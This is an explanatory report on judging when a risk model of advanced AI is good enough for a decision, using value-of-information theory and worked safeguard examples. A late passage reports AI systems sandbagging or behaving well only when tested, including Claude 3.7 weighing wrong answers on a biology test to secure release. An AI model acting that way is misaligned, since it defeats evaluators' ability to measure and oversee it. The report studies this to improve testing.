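# Deciding when a catastrophic-risk model of advanced AI is good enough

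## Threat models and the decisions they serve

A threat model of advanced AI describes, step by step, how an AI system could lead to serious harm. AI companies, researchers and regulators use threat models to reason about catastrophes that have not happened yet. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), large developers commonly consider scenarios in which their products help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or automate AI research.

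A threat model may be a page of prose or a network of dozens of estimated quantities. An analyst can always extend either one by adding another kind of attacker, splitting a step in two or interviewing one more expert, but each addition takes time and money. So anyone who relies on a threat model has to judge when it is good enough, and the answer depends on the decision they will use it to make.

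Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that "risk modeling" has no universally accepted definition and that "threat modeling" suggests a human adversary, which some AI risks lack. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also treat threat modeling as the branch of risk modeling that deals with adversaries. In this report, "threat model" has a broader meaning that covers deliberate misuse, accidents and systems that escape human control, whether or not the model includes numbers. A "risk model" is a threat model that also estimates likelihood and severity.

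### What a threat model contains

The standard account of risk comes from two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

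R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They also distinguish risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

The distinction matters for AI because most of what developers measure is hazard. A high score on a hacking test shows that a system could help a criminal, but not how many criminals would use it, whom they would target, or how much they would steal. Touzet and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks themselves. An analyst needs the causal path to get from a capability to a risk, so a full risk model includes a hazard, a causal path, a likelihood and a harm.

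*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, using a six-step method from the research group SaferAI. In one of them, a criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. The hazard is an AI system that can find and exploit flaws in software. The attackers get in through a flaw in an application that the company exposes to the internet, and run their own code. They copy the company's data, encrypt the originals, and demand payment to unlock the files and keep the stolen data private. The analysts estimate the likelihood from the number of such groups, how often each one attacks in a year, and the chance that an attack gets through every necessary step. The harm is the damage in dollars from one successful attack.

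Multiplying these four estimates gives the expected damage per year. The analysts calculate this for attackers with and without useful AI, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI. AI raised the damage mainly by adding attacks in some scenarios, and by making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging in others.

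Expected loss is probability multiplied by damage. For a single scenario, TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives it as E(d) = p × d, in money per year. For scenarios that do not overlap, the expected losses add up.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence rather than probability times consequence, because multiplying the two loses information. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected loss as the certain loss of $10 million, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They instead represented risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much, and they used a family of curves to show the analyst's uncertainty about the first one. Expected loss is still very convenient, because a decision-maker can compare it directly with the cost of prevention.

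### What people decide with them

Kaplan and Garrick insisted that risk analysis is meant to inform decisions. They argued that no risk is acceptable on its own, since a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it. For advanced AI, the main decisions concern release, safeguards, delay, research spending and regulation.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the release decision includes how, and under what conditions, a developer makes a system available. A developer that finds the remaining risk too high can add protections, halt the release or recall a system already on the market. The form of access alone can determine whether the risk is acceptable. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks and conclude that the same AI model can be unacceptable as a free download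 or a public service, yet potentially acceptable for vetted customers or internal use.

Decisions about safeguards require an estimate of how much risk the safeguards could remove. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a six-parameter model of one narrow threat, an epidemic started with an engineered virus by a lone attacker or very small group. He estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI systems enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers to plan. This increase amounts to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, a loss he values at roughly $100 billion.

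The other half of the calculation is how much safeguards would reduce that danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and guarded them against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals), and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A developer cannot pass that law, so its own measures would not necessarily achieve the whole reduction.

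A developer deciding whether to hold a system back until its safeguards are ready needs to estimate when the danger will arrive, as well as how likely it is. The timing is hard to predict. Most of the surveyed experts expected the dangerous capabilities to appear between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model had already shown one of them by April 2025, when it matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

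Research funders and evaluators use risk models to find the gaps in knowledge that matter. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests finding the estimate whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk, or the one most influenced by disagreement among experts, and aiming the next experiment at it. Regulators have to write rules that fit many developers, including any capability or risk thresholds that trigger safeguards. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Applying such a threshold requires an estimate of harm as well as capability.

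### Enough for one decision, too little for another

A model that serves one of these decisions well may be useless for another. For example, the survey of epidemic risk estimated what would happen if AI reached a certain level of skill, and those estimates may be good enough for deciding whether safeguards are worth having. But its forecasts of when AI would reach that level would have misled anyone who used them to schedule work on the safeguards.

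Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew a general version of this point from a workshop of 22 experts. Rough estimates are often enough to rank protective measures, because two risk models may disagree widely about the yearly damage and still agree that measure A beats measure B. Showing that a system stays below a limit requires an upper bound, which is much harder to get. Any model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so its total tends to be too low. If the modelled scenarios alone are bad enough to warrant a safeguard, the missing ones only strengthen the case for it, but such an underestimate cannot justify leaving the safeguard out.

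The cyberattack models show the same split. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues collected estimates from nine human experts and, separately, from language models playing the part of experts. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places more than ten times as large. Estimates that far apart are too unreliable a basis for a dollar limit, and the analysts advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They tentatively offer comparisons instead. AI seemed to help attackers most with getting in, running their code and doing the final damage. A security team choosing where to strengthen its defences can use this finding even if the totals are badly off.

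A single calculation can settle one release decision and leave another open. Anterola and colleagues start from a figure of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a developer could keep the added harm from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year only by cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. That implies about $67 billion of added harm a year under public access. Even if the true cybercrime total is at the bottom of the range, the added harm would be about $13 billion, so public release fails the test anywhere in the range. Whether release to vetted customers passes depends on the true total and on how well the vetting works, which the analysts could only guess. The dollar amounts deserve little trust, because the analysts chose illustrative inputs by guesswork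 and compared a yearly total with a legal trigger meant for single incidents, but the difference between the two decisions is still clear.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer is about to release an AI system that could contribute to a catastrophe costing $10 billion. The probability of that catastrophe in any one year is p. The developer can add safeguards that cost $40 million a year and reduce p by 80%.

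The safeguards prevent an expected loss of 0.8 × p × $10 billion a year. They pay for themselves when that exceeds $40 million:

p > $40 million ÷ (0.8 × $10 billion) = 0.5%

This 0.5% is the switch point, the value of an uncertain quantity at which the preferred option changes. The developer does better with the safeguards only if the quantity is above that value.

After some modelling, the developer assigns a 70% probability to p = 0.1% and a 30% probability to p = 2%. The higher value applies if some route to the catastrophe is much easier than it looks. The mean is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%, which is above the switch point. The table shows the expected yearly loss under each option, including the cost of the safeguards.

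| Option | If p = 0.1% | If p = 2% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $10 million | $200 million | $67 million |
| Safeguards | $42 million | $80 million | $53.4 million |

So the developer should add the safeguards, because their expected net benefit is $13.6 million a year. They will probably turn out to be a waste, since in the likelier case, p = 0.1%, they cost $32 million more than they save. But in the less likely case their net benefit is large enough to outweigh that loss, even after each case is weighted by its probability.

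Putting a dollar value on the harm is a large simplification. Real catastrophes kill and injure people, and Kaplan and Garrick would keep deaths and property damage on separate scales. Righetti's conversion is a little over $8 million per death, and a different value would change every figure that depends on it. The example also counts harm to everyone, so a company that considered only its own share of the $10 billion would find the safeguards less attractive. Finally, the example treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to the average loss, which Kaplan and Garrick warned against. A decision-maker who especially feared the $10 billion outcome would want the safeguards at some values of p below 0.5%.

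### Two ways to get it wrong

One error is to act on a model too early, when further work would have changed the choice. Suppose the developer models only the familiar routes to the catastrophe, omits the 30% chance of something much worse, and arrives at p = 0.1%. Safeguards costing $40 million then appear to prevent only $8 million of expected loss, so the developer does not adopt them.

The opposite error is to keep refining a model when the refinement cannot affect the choice. This is an easy mistake to make because the more detailed model looks better. The developer might commission a study to learn whether the bad case is 2% or closer to 3%. At 3% the mean rises to 0.97%, but the developer was going to add the safeguards anyway, so the study does not change its decision. Such work also takes scarce expert time. Murray and colleagues found that one risk model could take up to a month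 of part-time work from experts with a rare mix of skills.

By contrast, a study of whether the bad case is possible at all could change the developer's decision. If it ruled that case out, p would be 0.1% and the developer could save its $40 million.

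## Sufficiency for a purpose: the idea of a requisite model

The developer in the worked example did not need a study precise enough to distinguish 2% from 3%, because it was going to add the safeguards either way. Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, developed this kind of reasoning into a theory. In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), he called a model requisite if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. Such a model can be crude, or wrong about things that do not affect the decision.

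### Working until the intuitions run out

In Phillips's approach, the people responsible for the decision, whom he calls the problem owners, build the model together with a specialist in decision analysis. They start with a simple model and discuss its results, which usually make someone uneasy. The model may leave out something that person knows, or the person may have misjudged the problem, so the group revises the model to find out which.

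The group also runs sensitivity analyses, changing an assumption to see whether the results change. These often give people new intuitions about the problem, which lead to further revisions. When no new intuitions arise, the model is requisite and the group can stop.

Phillips had already described a case in *Requisite decision modelling* (1982). A company had to choose between an old product, which the government might soon ban, and an improved one, which would escape the ban but might lose customers to competitors that used microchips. A decision tree (a diagram of options and chance events) set out the consequences over ten years. The directors ran the last sensitivity analyses themselves, making the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. By that point no director believed all the assumptions, so they agreed on the new product, although they still disagreed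 about the uncertainties.

This is useful where experts disagree as much as they do about AI. In the worked example, the safeguards are the better choice whenever the chance of the bad case is above about 21%, so board members whose estimates range from 25% to 60% could agree on the decision without agreeing on the number.

But the directors' test can go badly wrong for catastrophes. Suppose the developer's board starts from p = 0.1%, where the safeguards look like a waste, and raises p until the choice switches at 0.5%. No member believes p is that high, since they all think 0.1% is the likelier value, so the board leaves the safeguards out. Yet the 30% chance of p = 2% made the safeguards worth having. Disbelief is a good enough reason to dismiss the pessimistic assumptions when mistakes in either direction are about equally bad. When one mistake is much worse, the board has to ask how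 probable those assumptions are and how much it would lose if they were true.

### Adequate for what, and for whom

After nearly twenty years as a model builder and consultant, Weil (1983) argued in *What is an Adequate Model?* that any fixed standard will be too strict for some jobs and too lax for others. He also argued that setting the standard high for safety would make most modelling wastefully perfectionist. Other modellers had been looking for a standard that would apply everywhere, and they usually counted a model as valid if its output matched historical data closely enough.

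Weil compared two models he had helped build for the same life insurance business. The first, from 1975, used about 600 variables to model the growth of a single product and simulated the causes of sales and profits in depth. The second, from 1980, used about 1,000 variables to model marketing strategies for the whole range of products, but took more of the outside conditions as given. Both matched most of the historical figures to within about 10%, so historical fit alone did not distinguish them. Weil nevertheless considered the first more valid for forecasting, while the second was highly reliable for comparing the financial results of different policies. The cyberattack models differed in the same way.

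Weil proposed four tests in place of a fixed standard. A model's cost should be in proportion to the stakes, managers should trust it enough to act on it, its results should be specific enough to act on, and the decisions it supports should be correct. Managers can judge the first three at the time, but the fourth may take years. The 1975 model passed an early version of the fourth test when its forecasts were much more accurate than those from conventional methods. A threat model of a catastrophe has no such record, and acquiring one would require catastrophes to happen.

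Without the fourth test, Weil's standard is largely about whether a model persuades people. He regarded senior decision-makers as the most important judges of a model, and one question he attributed to them is "Is it an effective weapon for getting what I need to be successful?" The answer could be yes even for a threat model that is badly wrong.

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) defines a model as adequate for a purpose if using it achieves that purpose. This definition does not depend on anyone being persuaded. She distinguishes success on one occasion from reliable success across a type of use. The model has to suit its user, the method and the circumstances, as well as fit the world. A very accurate set of equations fails as an explanation if its users cannot follow it. One of her examples is a study of water policy in the Rhine delta, where the model had to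 run fast enough for the team to explore many policies within a five-year programme.

In *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), Parker cites the example of climate researchers who gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

The user matters for AI because the people who build a threat model are often not the ones who rely on it. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Her case comes from microbiome research, but the problem applies to threat models too. A developer may write a threat model to choose between safeguards, and a regulator may later use it to judge whether the system is safe enough to sell. The regulator might not know which estimates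 the developer's staff had guessed.

Parker's definition also leaves a practical problem because analysts often cannot test adequacy directly. Engineers do not want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether their model predicts how the radioactive material would spread. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but if the ground there is flatter, success is only weak evidence that the model would work at the reactor. Similarly, an analyst can check a ransomware model against past attacks, but most of those attackers did not have today's AI systems.

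Under Phillips's criterion, a group can observe that it has stopped producing new intuitions, but its model may still be inadequate. Parker's definition describes real success, which nobody can observe in advance when the model is about a catastrophe.

### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage met a version of this problem when he set out the principles of Bayesian decision theory, under which people should choose the option with the highest expected value given their own probabilities. He thought the theory applied only in what he called small worlds and called it "preposterous" to use it outside them, as the economist Ken Binmore points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, because you can consider every relevant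 possibility in advance, whereas in a large world you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. In an example from *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds*, a manufacturer designing a tin can to use as little metal as possible is in a small world, but one designing an aircraft's flight control system is in a large one.

Any threat model of advanced AI must represent a large world with a small one, so analysts need to know when a small-world answer is good enough. Joyce (1999), in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, proposed that people should decide only when they feel confident that fuller reflection would not overturn their ranking of the options. Applied to models, this means that a coarse model is adequate if a finer one would leave the ranking unchanged.

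Belkoniene and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2019), in *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs*, illustrate the condition with a choice between three sandwiches. Sarah wants to give her nephew one he will like. She can recognise the tuna sandwich, but she is 55% confident that he dislikes tuna. She believes that the sandwich on the right contains almond butter, which he likes, and the one in the middle peanut butter. On this simple model, she should give him the one on the right. But he has a severe peanut allergy, and she is only 80% sure which of the two nut butter sandwiches is which.

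Putting numbers on the outcomes shows when the simple model fails. Let a sandwich he likes score 1, a sandwich he dislikes 0, and an allergic reaction −L. The tuna then has an expected score of 0.45, and the sandwich on the right has 0.8 − 0.2L. Tuna is the better choice whenever L is above 1.75, and a life-threatening reaction is far worse than that. If peanuts only made him dislike the sandwich (L = 0), the simple model would give the right answer. How unlikely an outcome must be before an analyst can safely ignore it depends on what is at stake.

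Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, worked out conditions under which the best choice in a small world is guaranteed to be part of the best choice in the large one. Two conditions are enough. One is that the uncertain matters in the model are statistically independent of those outside it. The other concerns how their values combine:

U = U₁ + U₂ + kU₁U₂

Here U₁ is the value of what happens within the model, U₂ is the value of what happens outside it, and k is a constant. If k is zero, the two values simply add up. If not, the formula rearranges to:

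1 + kU = (1 + kU₁)(1 + kU₂)

Both factors on the right must be positive. Because the two parts are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The omitted matters therefore multiply the result for every option in the model by the same positive amount, so they cannot change the options' order.

A threat model can easily break these conditions. Suppose a developer models criminals who use its AI system through the company's website, but leaves out the possibility that someone steals the system and runs it elsewhere. Safeguards on the website would not stop a thief. If theft is likely, the safeguards prevent less harm than the model implies, and they may not be worth their cost. But the developer could safely leave out an unrelated lawsuit that would cost it the same amount with or without the safeguards. When a model breaks the conditions, the choice based on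 it may still be right, because Grant and Quiggin showed only that the conditions are sufficient, but it is no longer guaranteed to be.

An analyst cannot confirm the conditions using the model alone, because both refer to things the model leaves out. Joyce's condition is no easier to check. The direct test would be to build the finer model and compare the answers, but anyone who had the finer model would use it, and could then ask the same question about an even finer one. Even calculating what a refinement is worth requires estimating how likely it is to change the choice.

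The remaining evidence is indirect, such as how often similar models have failed. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) cites limited evidence suggesting that in 20–30% of groundwater modelling analyses, new data invalidate the underlying conception of the system. Not every such failure would have changed a decision. Still, groundwater modellers can drill wells to check their assumptions, while someone modelling an AI catastrophe has much less evidence to check theirs against, so a feeling of confidence in such a model deserves some suspicion.

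### When a group stops too soon

Phillips's rule works only if people keep having intuitions for as long as something important is left to find. A group might fall silent for other reasons. If its members all have the same background, they may all miss the same pathway. Phillips's meetings typically lasted two intensive days, and a tired group may go quiet with plenty left to say. Some groups have also settled on an answer before they start.

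*Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support* (Humphreys and Wisudha, 1990) includes Phillips's account of a group like this. The head office of a shampoo company had complained that one of its national businesses spent too much on advertising. The managers came to the meeting intending to justify the spending, but the facilitator asked what they would do with the money if they cut their television advertising. By the end of the second day, they had told their advertising agencies to cut their budgets by 10%, doubled the promotions budget and ordered a new distribution plan. Left to themselves, they might have refined their case for the advertising until nobody felt uneasy, without comparing it with anything else. The case shows that a question from outside can lead a group to reconsider a problem it thought was settled. It does not show that the new plan was better, because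 Phillips gives no sales figures.

Phillips was aware of this danger, and thought a requisite model more likely to be adequate if the problem owners held a variety of views and used adversarial argument well, and if the specialist was neutral. His colleagues studied 47 of these meetings and found some evidence about which groups most need such safeguards. Senior executives restructured their models about twice as often as general managers, who mostly adjusted the numbers within their original structure. A closer study of 12 meetings found that groups under threat, for example from falling profits, considered fewer options and fewer criteria. Most of the meetings came from two companies, and the researchers offered the findings only as working hypotheses. If they are right, a group's having nothing more to add is the weakest evidence that its model is adequate when the group is under pressure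 and has never changed its first structure. A developer racing to release a product could easily be in that position.

A group can also fail in the opposite way, by never running out of new intuitions. The National Research Council found that modellers often add more detail than they need. One regulatory modeller said that outside parties also want their concerns included in the model, even when these don't affect its results. Bringing in a variety of views, as Phillips recommends, could make this worse. Joyce's condition suggests counting only the intuitions that could plausibly reverse the choice. The group can note the others without changing the model.

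Outside review is the usual protection against stopping work on a model too soon. The National Research Council asks for reviewers who are independent of the modellers and at least as expert. Weil was less keen on peer review because he thought it encouraged people to judge models out of context and by absolute standards. Modellers can meet both concerns by telling the reviewers what the decision is and asking them to find a plausible change to the model that would reverse it.

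A group that wants a particular answer should also settle its stopping rule before it sees any results. Parker notes that engineers sometimes do this for parts of a model, for example by requiring a component's results to be within 5% of observed values. A catastrophe model has few observed values to check against, so its rule would have to concern procedure. A developer could promise to keep working until two outside reviewers in a row had tried and failed to reverse the choice the model supports. This would stop the developer from declaring the model finished as soon as the answer suited it, but would not help if the reviewers shared the developer's blind spots.

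If reviewers keep finding ways to reverse the choice, the developer can still use the model for a less demanding purpose. Parker recommends this when it is unclear whether a model is adequate for its original purpose. Climate models may still show which long-term changes are possible when scientists cannot trust them to predict those changes within a stated margin of error. Similarly, a threat model that cannot support a probability estimate may still identify a pathway that the safeguards need to block.

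## Whether more evidence could change the choice

If a reviewer finds a plausible way to reverse a choice, the developer has a reason to gather more evidence but still has to decide how much to spend on it. Decision analysts approach this through the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

The decision analyst Ronald Howard explained why the value of information needed its own theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Claude Shannon's measure of information, from his theory of communication, depended only on probabilities, and Howard wanted one that also counted consequences. By Shannon's measure, if you are equally likely to lose everything in the stock market and to have whale steak for supper, news of either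 event is equally informative.

### Perfect information

The standard derivation of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is in Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They imagine an experiment that reveals the truth exactly. For each possible truth, they compare the option a decision-maker would choose on learning it with the option they would choose now. Learning that truth is worth the difference between the two options' results, or nothing if the options are the same. The EVPI is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each truth.

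In the worked example, the developer would add the safeguards if it had to choose now. The table shows the developer's yearly loss if it could first learn which case it was in.

| | If p = 0.1% | If p = 2% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose now (safeguards) | $42 million | $80 million | $53.4 million |
| Choose after learning p | $10 million (no safeguards) | $80 million (safeguards) | $31 million |
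| Value of learning p | $32 million | $0 | $22.4 million |

Let L(a, θ) be the loss from option a when the truth is θ, and let E stand for the average over possible truths. Then:

EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E[minₐ L(a, θ)]

The first term is the loss when the developer chooses before learning θ, and the second is the loss when it chooses afterwards. Here the difference is $53.4 million − $31 million = $22.4 million a year. This is also the average cost of wrongly acting now, since the developer has a 70% chance of wasting $32 million.

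EVPI is useful because it is easy to calculate. The developer can know that no study of p can be worth more than $22.4 million a year without designing a study or guessing how accurate it would be. If every serious proposal costs more than that, the developer can stop looking.

All of this value comes from the chance to drop the safeguards. With perfect information, the developer would drop them in the safer case, and the average yearly probability of the catastrophe would rise from 0.13% to 0.19%. At the prices in the example, the savings outweigh the extra expected harm. So a high EVPI does not mean that a study would make anyone safer. A developer that gave the bad case only a 10% chance would start without safeguards, and its EVPI of $12 million would come entirely from the chance to add them.

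EVPI is highest, at about $25 million, when the chance of the bad case is 21%, because the two options then look equally good. EVPI falls to zero when the developer is certain of either case.

These figures count every dollar of loss equally. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two other measures for people who are more averse to large losses. One is the expected increase in utility, and the other is the buying price, the most a person should pay for the information.

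Real models usually have many uncertain inputs, and analysts calculate EVPI by simulation. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, did this for a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors could use the model to give aggressive treatment only to patients whose risk was above 2%, or they could treat everyone. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model looked slightly better. The analysts then resampled the data 10,000 times, and treating everyone did better in 24.1% of the resamples.

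Even with a 24% chance of having picked the wrong strategy, perfect information was worth only half a correctly treated patient per 1,000 decisions, because the two strategies were so close. The loss still matters because there are so many decisions. The United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year, so the expected loss is about 400 patients a year who miss a treatment they need. Similarly, the developer's $22.4 million is for one year and one product, so a finding that stayed valid for three years would be worth roughly three times as much.

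### One unknown at a time

A developer cannot usually commission a study of everything, so it needs to know what each separate unknown is worth. Howard showed how to work this out with an imaginary clairvoyant who reveals one quantity and leaves the rest uncertain. If x is the quantity revealed and y is everything else:

EVPI(x) = minₐ E[L(a, x, y)] − Eₓ[minₐ E[L(a, x, y) | x]]

The inner average is over y, because the decision-maker still does not know it when choosing.

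His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest competing bid anything from $0 to $2 million, with every value in each range equally likely. The best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost in advance would be worth only about $10,000 to the company. Learning the lowest competing bid would be worth $281,000, or 27 times as much, although its range is only twice as wide. Knowing the competing bid would let the company control whether it wins, whereas knowing its own cost would only help it avoid bad contracts.

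Learning both would be worth about $302,000, more than the sum of their separate values, because a company that knew both could never lose money.

The values of two unknowns can also overlap. Suppose the developer is unsure how bad its bad case is. Instead of being 2%, p in that case has a two-thirds chance of being 1% and a one-third chance of being 4%. The average is still 2%, so the choice and the expected losses don't change.

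If the developer knew it was in the bad case, a study that could only move p between 1% and 4% would be worth nothing, because p would stay above the switch point of 0.5%. A study that could only move p between 0.05% and 0.2% would also be worth nothing if the developer knew it was in the safer case, because p would stay below the switch point.

But the developer does not know which case it is in, so the test has to use its overall estimate after the evidence comes in. If the study showed only that the probability in the bad case is 1%, the developer's overall probability would be 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37%. That is below the switch point, so the developer would drop the safeguards and save $10.4 million on average. The study has a two-thirds chance of producing this result, so it is worth $6.9 million. An analyst who compared 1% and 4% with the switch point separately would have dismissed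 the study.

Learning which case applies is worth $22.4 million. Also learning the size of the bad case adds no value, because the size doesn't affect the choice once the developer knows which case applies.

### Tests that make mistakes

No real test is a clairvoyant. Raiffa and Schlaifer valued an imperfect study by working out, for each result z it could give, what the decision-maker would then choose. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is:

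EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E_z[minₐ E[L(a, θ) | z]]

Suppose the developer can test whether it is in the bad case. The test flags 90% of high-risk cases but wrongly flags 20% of low-risk ones, so the developer can expect a flag 41% of the time (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%). By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the developer's probability of the bad case from 30% to 66%, and a clear result lowers it to 5%.

After a flag the developer keeps the safeguards, which it was going to do anyway, so the flag is worth nothing. A clear result brings the probability below 21%, and the developer drops the safeguards. In 56% of all cases it does so correctly and saves $32 million. In 3% of all cases the test has missed a real danger, and the mistake costs $120 million:

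0.56 × $32 million − 0.03 × $120 million = $14.3 million

The value depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of high-risk cases that the test flags. The next table keeps the false alarm rate at 20%.

| Detection rate | Chance of the bad case after a clear result | Choice after a clear result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.1% | Drop the safeguards | $14.3 million |
| 60% | 17.6% | Drop the safeguards | $3.5 million |
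| 50% | 21.1% | Keep the safeguards | $0 |

At 50%, a clear result still lowers the chance of the bad case from 30% to just over 21%. That is very slightly above the level at which the choice would change, so the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the test showed, and paying for the test would be a waste.

The developer should compare the net value of each study, which is EVSI minus the cost of the study, including any cost of waiting for it. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the expected net gain of sampling. If the 90% test costs $5 million, its net value is $9.3 million. The same calculation applies to time spent refining the model itself.

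They also found a limit on how much further testing can be worth. The value still available after a study is EVPI minus EVSI, here $22.4 million − $14.3 million = $8.1 million on average, so no larger version of the test could justify more than that in extra spending. Once the developer has its result, further evidence could be worth at most $6.1 million if the result was clear and $10.9 million if it was a flag.

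### Why free evidence should not hurt, and when it does

The value of evidence was not negative in any of these cases. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a single rational agent's expected utility.

The proof is short, and *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) sets out a version of it. An agent's possible probabilities after a test, weighted by how likely each is, must average to its probability before the test. In the example, the test has a 41% chance of raising the developer's probability to 66% and a 59% chance of lowering it to 5%, which averages to 30%. So if the developer planned to keep the safeguards regardless of the result, it would expect to lose $53.4 million, the same as without the test. Since it could always follow that plan, choosing the best option after each result can't raise its expected loss.

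*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a more general version of Good's theorem and concludes that buyers who can inspect information for free, and then decline to buy it, will want to inspect more and more of it. Any reason to stop gathering evidence therefore has to come from the resources it takes, not from Good's theorem.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's assumptions and the people who showed that it can fail without them. One assumption is that nobody else reacts when the agent learns something. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that such reactions can leave everyone worse off. For instance, a developer that publishes the results of a dangerous-capability test may tell criminals which system to use.

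The agent's choice must also not change how probable each possible truth is. Attackers might break this assumption by putting more effort into attacking if they noticed that the developer had dropped its safeguards.

Good's argument also assumes that the agent will later act as it now plans to. Graves (1989) points out that the argument is about evidence the agent already has, whereas deciding to gather evidence is about the future, and he restated the argument to include time. The difference matters in organisations. If managers would treat having run a test as permission to drop the safeguards, whatever the result, a free test would cost the developer $13.6 million a year.

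The last condition on the list, a technical one, is that the agent's prior probabilities must add up to 1 in the ordinary way, even across infinitely many possibilities. A model with two cases satisfies it automatically, but the theorem does not apply to an agent with only a range of probabilities. For agents who judge each option by its lowest expected value over such a range, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information still cannot harm them if they may ignore it, but can if they have to act on it.

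The value of evidence in Good's theorem also depends on the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how reliable the evidence is, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the developer thinks its test has a detection rate of 90%, but the true rate is 30%. It will drop the safeguards after every clear result and lose, on average, $7.3 million a year more than if it had never run the test.

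Evaluations of AI systems are open to this error because the system under test may affect the detection rate. Howard's list of reasons why information can be imperfect included "mendacity" in the source, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of advanced AI may become uninformative if evaluators do not allow for such behaviour. A system might recognise a test and behave well only there, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability. In an early instance, Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers on a biology test because a high score would prevent its release, then decided to answer correctly. The paper gives the example of a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure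 code at random on 1% of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would cut that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it could recognise every test and behave well, a perfect score would be just as likely from either kind of assistant, and the chance would still be 50%. Partial concealment also reduces a test's value. In the worked example, if a third of the high-risk systems that the test would have caught hid their abilities, the detection rate would fall from 90% to 60% and the test would lose three-quarters of its value.

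### Harms without a price

All the dollar values so far depend on pricing the catastrophe at $10 billion. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, adapted EVPI to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), for which he thought such a price might be inappropriate. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett therefore ranks options by cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar spent.

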